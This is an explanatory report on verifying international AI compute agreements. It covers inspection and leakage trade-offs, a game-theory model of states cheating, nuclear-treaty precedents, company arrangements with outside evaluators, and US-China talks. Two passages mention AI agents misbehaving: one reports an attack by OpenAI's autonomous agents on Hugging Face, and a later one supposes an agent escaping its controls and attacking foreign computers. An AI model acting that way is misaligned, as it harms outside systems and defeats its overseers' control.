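| Missile silos | Usually, often from satellites | Hardly at all |
| Fermenters | Rarely | Deeply |
| Large AI clusters | They can find the site but not tell its purpose | Deeply, unless the chips have their own building |
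| Small AI clusters | Rarely, and the site itself is hard to find | Deeply |

However, an AI agreement doesn't have to separate military from civilian use. If it limits the size of training runs, AI is more like missile silos, because inspectors need to count operations whether the model is military or civilian. If it forbids particular military uses, AI is more like fermenters, because inspectors need to know what people do with the model, and the same weights might both answer customers' questions and help plan an air strike.

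### Revealing less

To address the sceptics' concerns, inspectors could report only yes or no, for example on whether a site performed an undeclared run above the threshold. Daley calls the underlying requirement "filterability", meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the host can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole regime against a hostile state.

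Yes-or-no reports would reduce the problem but not remove it. A monthly answer for each of 100 sites comes to only 1,200 answers a year, yet a rival could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and power records to learn when a laboratory trains its models. No agreement can control what intelligence agencies infer from those other sources. Revealing the timing matters less under an agreement to give notice of large runs, because the parties have agreed to disclose when those runs happen.

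Military computing is a separate case because few governments will tell a rival what their armed forces are running. If military AI chips were kept in separate buildings, governments could exempt the work inside but let inspectors count the chips and meter the power. The size of the exemption would then matter more than its purpose. At half their peak speed, 1,000 exempt H100s would take more than six years to reach New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but only 23 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft forbids training. An agreement covering only frontier training could probably tolerate an exemption of that size, but MIRI's could not.

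Governments could also join in stages, as MIRI's draft proposes, and reveal little until they have seen the arrangements work. Daley suggests beginning with unofficial or parallel national exercises that measure what each monitoring system detects, what it leaks and how soon it gives warning. A state that backs out early has lost few secrets. But early stages will tend to involve the least sensitive sites, so a smooth start would be weak evidence of how governments will behave when inspectors ask to see more sensitive ones.

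An agreement could reward countries for joining. MIRI's draft offers members access to chips, which might attract countries that can't make their own but would have less effect on China. The Straits Times reported that Bessent told CNBC China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply. Trump has also said that China will make its own chips if the United States won't sell them.

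Some countries already want to be on the American side of this trade. In November the United States and nine partners in a supply-chain group called Pax Silica, including India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, VOA reports. The United States could one day make membership conditional on monitoring how chips are used. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by saying it opposed closed and exclusive groups, so rewarding America's partners might also make China less willing to cooperate.

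### When would two rivals keep an agreement?

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of when compliance pays. It has two players, which could be the United States and China, and each either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it. When one catches the other cheating, both abandon the agreement and race to build the most powerful AI. The model uses four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to each player of an agreement that both keep. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.
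- U(W) is the value of winning the race, on the same scale.
- P(doom) is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both players, which has a value of 0. Losing the race also has a value of 0.
- P(W | D) is the probability that the player who cheats first would win the race, if there is no catastrophe.

Neither player gains by cheating if:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The first two terms multiply to 1.35, so cheating is worthwhile only if the cheat's chance of winning, P(W | D), is above 1/1.35, or about 74%. Aarne and Petrie think that detecting the cheating quickly could keep the chance below that. If the chance of catastrophe were above one in three, cheating would not be worthwhile even if winning were certain.

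Suppose the first cheat would win 60% of the time. The payoffs are then:

| What happens | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 1 | 1 |
| First player cheats | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Both race from the start, with equal chances | 0.675 | 0.675 |

Both governments do best if both keep the agreement. But a government that expects the other to cheat would rather race from the start and get 0.675 than comply and get 0.54. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. The sceptics' pessimism could therefore come true because both governments share it, and monitoring could help by giving each a reason to expect the other to comply.

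The model has no separate probability of detection. Aarne and Petrie include the speed of detection in P(W | D), which they expect to be near 50% if the other side finds out quickly and can respond. If a cheat had a 50% chance of winning when caught early and a 95% chance otherwise, with the other numbers unchanged, inspectors would need to catch about 47% of violations early to make cheating unprofitable. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, they would need to catch about 88%.

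The result depends heavily on U(W), the value a government places on winning. Aarne and Petrie note that U(W) could be from 2 to 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and near 1 if states mostly wanted to keep what they have. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, even immediate detection fails to deter a government once U(W) exceeds about 2.2, because an even chance of winning is then worth the risk. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

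A country that is already ahead has less reason to join. If it had an 80% chance of winning, racing would be worth 1.08 to it under the example's assumptions, slightly more than the agreement. Its rival could expect only 0.27 from a race, so it could offer a concession and still do better than by racing. A trade deal would be enough to persuade the leader to join if it raised the agreement's value to the leader above 1.08.

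Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model is crude. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which makes racing look worse than it would to most governments. It includes only two options, compliance and cheating, but real states might also delay an inspection or do some suspicious research. It also assumes that any detected violation ends the agreement, although a state caught in a small one might regain trust by accepting closer inspection for a while.

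The model also leaves out countries outside the agreement, which is a more serious omission for partial monitoring. Suppose a third country has a 10% chance of winning if the two members hold back, and no chance if they race. The agreement is then worth only 0.9 to each member, and a member gains by cheating if that gives it more than a 67% chance of winning, down from 74% without the outsider. If the outsider's chance were above about 32%, each member would do better by racing, however quickly inspectors caught cheats. Outside compute can therefore undermine an agreement between members, as the sceptics argue, but only if the outsiders have a real chance of overtaking them.

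### Two nuclear precedents

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the countries discussed inspections of suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley says each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

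The 1963 test ban treaty shows that rivals can agree to restrict what they can check from a distance and leave the rest alone. An AI equivalent might cover training runs too large to hide and ignore smaller ones. But the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for decades, so the treaty did not stop either from improving its weapons. A single underground test was also unlikely to give a country lasting dominance, as some people fear a hidden training run would. And the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year, while the explosion needed to test a bomb did not shrink at that rate.

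Later arguments over test bans suggest how governments might dispute a compute threshold. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. In Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which Daley draws on, opponents of a complete ban assumed conditions that made muffling easy, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither side's idea of adequate verification followed from the science alone.

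To make such disputes harder to exploit, Daley recommends tests with disclosed funding, independent replication and agreed assumptions about the cheat. This also has a precedent in the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Its work shows that technical cooperation can come before political agreement, but AI negotiators are unlikely to have twenty years for it.

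The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a clear example of unequal monitoring. It recognises five members as nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members accept international inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament. Almost every country has joined, although India, Israel and Pakistan never did and North Korea left.

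States will therefore sometimes accept monitoring that more powerful states escape, especially if it also restrains their neighbours and brings some benefit. This is encouraging for an agreement in which the leading AI powers set rules for everyone else. It is much less relevant to one that would bind the United States and leave China free, because both are among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts from mandatory inspections. Frontier AI also has far more commercial value than a nuclear weapon, so the restricted countries would give up more. And the treaty defined its exempt group as the states that had tested a weapon before 1967, while the list of leading AI developers can change within a year.

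### What AI companies have let outsiders see

AI companies have begun to accept some outside scrutiny, though it is different from compute monitoring. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of several companies called for "pacing the frontier" of AI development, starting with embedded evaluators. These are outside researchers who work inside a company with access like an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* traces the idea to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

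Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much looser than Altman's promise of employee-like access, so a company could satisfy the accord without providing that access.

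Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving this access to six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what was redacted.

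Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank does not choose its regulator. CNA reports that experts have raised the same concern about independence at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

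In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

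This supports the sceptics' claim that useful evidence is often also a valuable secret. Showing the evidence to METR but not the public is a partial way round the problem, and may be enough for readers who trust METR. But a rival government would want its own people to see the evidence, and Anthropic has listed information about compute and training, which a compute inspector would need most, as too sensitive to publish.

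OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, falls well short of Altman's promise. Its four assessors are METR and three AI research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

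In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

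The rules also limit what the assessors can report from conversations. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. thezvi thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but not the September promise, and still welcomes it because OpenAI set it up voluntarily.

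These arrangements are some evidence against the sceptics. Anthropic gave outsiders deep access before most of its competitors did anything comparable, and METR published a report despite the redactions. But the evaluators study models and safety practices at companies that invited them. None of the announced work includes checking whether declared training runs account for all the work a company's chips could have done, or looking for undeclared chips.

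### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the American and Chinese governments have produced promises to communicate but no inspections. At a Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

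Progress on the channel was slow. According to VOA, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency notification system in September, but it was not yet working shortly before the leaders met again in November, and the two governments still communicated mostly through direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the two sides would use the November talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

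Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation that would control or suppress AI. His government had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days earlier. Back in Washington, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details of their content, timing or application.

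Bessent was more specific, saying the two leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a person involved. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported more generally that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also still have to decide what counts as a major operation.

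Compute monitoring would do little to verify that promise. Inspectors could not tell from a chip count or a record of a training run whether an officer approved a strike or merely pressed a button after a machine had decided. If military computing were exempt, they also could not see the relevant systems. The promise may have value as a statement of intent, but it does not show that either country will accept checks on training.

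Through an incident channel, a government chooses to tell another that something has gone wrong, perhaps that an AI agent has escaped its controls and attacked foreign computers. This could prevent an accident from looking like a deliberate attack, and it requires no inspector to enter a data centre. In a system for checking compute, by contrast, inspectors test what a government or company has declared, even when it would prefer not to be inspected. The warning agreement that Daley outlines is a checking system, because inspectors would check the notices.

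### What would show who is right

A working incident channel would be useful, but it would barely weaken the sceptics' case, since they don't deny that rivals will exchange messages when both benefit. A better test would be for the United States and China each to open one large AI data centre to the other for a year, allowing chip counts, power readings and at least one visit at short notice. If both kept this up after their first serious dispute, while other countries stayed outside the arrangement, it would be strong evidence against the claim that states won't accept partial monitoring.

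Companies could provide evidence sooner. One of them could let an evaluator compare its declared training runs with its total chip-hours and publish whether they matched, even if its competitors refused. Its response to an unwelcome result would be more informative than its decision to let the evaluator in. If Anthropic or OpenAI renewed an evaluator's access after a damaging report, that would suggest that companies can continue to accept voluntary scrutiny when it does them some harm. Ending or restricting access after the first such report would give the sceptics a good example.

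Refusals are harder to interpret, because a government that turns down inspections today may be waiting for equipment that doesn't leak its secrets. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if independent attackers failed to extract secrets from the equipment, the tests met a standard that both governments had set in advance, and one government then demanded a stricter standard without new evidence. It would also be stronger if a member of the agreement used inspection data to plan a cyberattack, or left because an outsider was catching up.

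Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Naming a compute threshold, or a single site that the other country's inspectors could visit, would give people on both sides of the argument something to test, which another statement in favour of guardrails would not.
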